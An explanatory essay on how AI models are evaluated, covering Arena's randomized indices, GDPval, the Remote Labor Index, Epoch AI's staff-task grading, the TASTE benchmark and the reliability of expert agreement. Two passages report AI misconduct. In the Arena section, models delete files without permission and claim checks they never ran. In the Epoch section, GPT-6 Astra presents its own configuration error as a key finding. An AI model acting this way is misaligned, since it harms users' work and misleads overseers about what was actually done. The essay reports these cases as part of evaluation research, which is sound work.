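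Arena assigns models to sessions at random, so no model gets easier tasks or more generous users except by chance. A model's effect is the expected result if every session used that model, minus the expected result if sessions were split equally among all the models. For example, if three models succeed on 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks, the average is 60% and their effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. If Arena gave half the sessions to the best model and a quarter to each of the others, the raw average would be 62.5%. Arena reweights the sessions to correct for such imbalances.

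Random assignment is better than comparing models that users picked for themselves, but it gives less protection to signals that exist only after something has gone wrong. Suppose two agents each receive 50 easy tasks and 10 hard ones. The better agent fails all 10 hard tasks and no easy ones, then fixes five after the user objects, a rate of 50%. The weaker agent fails all the hard tasks and 40 easy ones, then fixes three hard and 36 easy ones, a rate of 78%. The weaker agent looks more responsive to correction, although it leaves 11 tasks unfixed and the better agent leaves five. Bash recovery can mislead in the same way.

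Arena updated its methodology on 18 November 2026. Its *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, covers over a million sessions and lists four signals: task completion, praise versus complaint, steerability and bash reliability. The scores below are for models at their highest effort setting.

| Model | Coding index | Task completion | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 |
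| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,313 | 1,277 | $5.53 |

Fable leads the index by 107 points but is eight points behind Sonnet on task completion, so its lead must come from the other signals, two of which record how users respond to the agent. Someone who only wants the task finished could reasonably choose Sonnet at a quarter of the cost.

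In October, Arena also introduced an Alignment Index for conduct that users may not notice. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the index measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Arena compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they had not. Evaluators can detect such false claims from an agent's log but not from a web search.

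### GDPval and comparisons with professionals

A web search or a log can't show whether a legal brief is persuasive or a care plan suits a patient, so evaluators can ask professionals in those fields. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work and completed each one themselves.

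Other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with the professional's on a public set of 220 tasks, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

An automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another (71%). This kind of comparison can make a grader look better than it is when people often disagree. OpenAI also found that Claude did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. An expert's overall choice can therefore combine correctness and presentation, much as a lay voter's does, although the expert is better able to notice errors.

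The result also depends on which tasks the designers choose. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and web design, and human evaluators compare the model's work on each project with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. GPT-5.2, an older model, had scored far higher on GDPval.

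In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They argue that a benchmark for the best models should cover the fields where those models will matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and have built a rival benchmark on that principle. Both choices are defensible because they suit different purposes. A government studying employment needs a benchmark that covers common jobs, while an investor may care more about a few valuable ones.

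### Equal benchmark scores, unequal work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. Staff grade the results against a rubric listing what they would expect from a human colleague. In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were also close, at 164 and 166 respectively (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

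The next versions also had roughly equal index scores, but the quality of their work differed much more. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center. The models also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a reason not to use them for this grading.

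The 17-point gap does not show that the index is wrong. The index summarises many benchmarks, while Epoch AI's test covers a handful of jobs at one organisation, so a few tasks can have a large effect on its average. But a buyer with similar work would learn more from the hand grading than from the index.

A score of 65% can also overstate how much of the job a model has done. Hong and colleagues point out that models may satisfy the easier items and miss the ones that make the work usable. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 put too much information into a chart, while an Epoch AI designer produced a clean, simple one.

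Any competent researcher could confirm the mistake in the experiment by reading the settings. The complaint about the chart depends more on taste, though designers have good reasons for it. Readers could test it by trying to find each chart's main point. A rubric that scores such items separately preserves this difference, which a single preference between two pieces of work would hide.

### Predicting researchers' choices

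Research proposals are harder still to grade, because their value depends on results that do not yet exist. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict which proposals experienced AI safety researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal received four independent scores, which the researchers revised after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

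Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another on 53% of comparisons, hardly better than chance. After the discussions, agreement with researchers from the other pair was slightly lower, at 49%. Among judgements made with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but each figure comes from only about 70 comparisons, so the rise could be chance.

The benchmark has 92 pairs in which one confident researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores implied the same choice in an estimated 77% of cases. Claude Fable 5 was the best model, at 60%, and the others scored no better than chance. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting.

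A model that guessed on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and the real range is wider because some proposals appear in more than one pair. Even Fable 5's result is therefore weak evidence of skill. It got 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions right, which implies that it got only about four of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. In same-question pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this.

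The comparison between models and people is not entirely even. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models had not. The reply accepted that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked to each other. Another reader estimated that researchers had spent about ten minutes per proposal, which the reader considered too little for a considered opinion. The 77% agreement was also measured on pairs of proposals selected for being clear, so it does not show how well researchers judge proposals in general.

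### When expert preference is evidence of correctness

High agreement among experts does not show that they are right. Suppose that in every GDPval comparison one piece of work really is better, and that each expert independently recognises it with the same probability *p*. Leaving out ties, two experts agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². An agreement rate of 71% then implies that each expert is right 82% of the time, and that a majority of three would be right 92% of the time. But a 71% agreement rate is equally consistent with experts who make no mistakes and have different tastes, in which case asking more experts would only show which taste is more common.

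The reasons for a disagreement help to distinguish these cases. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions to find out why researchers had disagreed.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Misreading, confusing text or not knowing about earlier research | 32% |
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will work elsewhere | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
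| Doubt about how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Researchers can resolve much of the 32% by rereading the proposal or searching the literature. Disagreements about whether a technique will work are also about facts, but settling them requires an experiment. Until someone runs it, an expert's preference is a forecast, and how far to trust it depends on how often the expert's earlier forecasts came true. The 21% is a matter of informed taste, because two researchers could know everything about a proposal, including how it would turn out, and still disagree about whether a safe, modest result is worth more than a small chance of an important one.

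There is some evidence that experts' forecasts are useful. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) compared reviewers' assessments of research proposals with later publications, citations and online attention. Reviewers' accuracy in predicting these outcomes depended on their expertise in the proposal's field. This suggests that *TASTE* might have produced better labels if its researchers had judged only within their own specialities, as Baig and colleagues recommend for future studies.

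Models have also done poorly at predicting citations. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* ranked 38 papers by how quickly they gathered citations, then had models compare the papers' core ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the ranking poorly. Citations are an outcome rather than an opinion about a proposal, but they partly reflect what other researchers like, and a flawed paper can attract many. A more direct test would be to carry out both proposals in each of a sample of pairs and have researchers who do not know the original scores judge the results.
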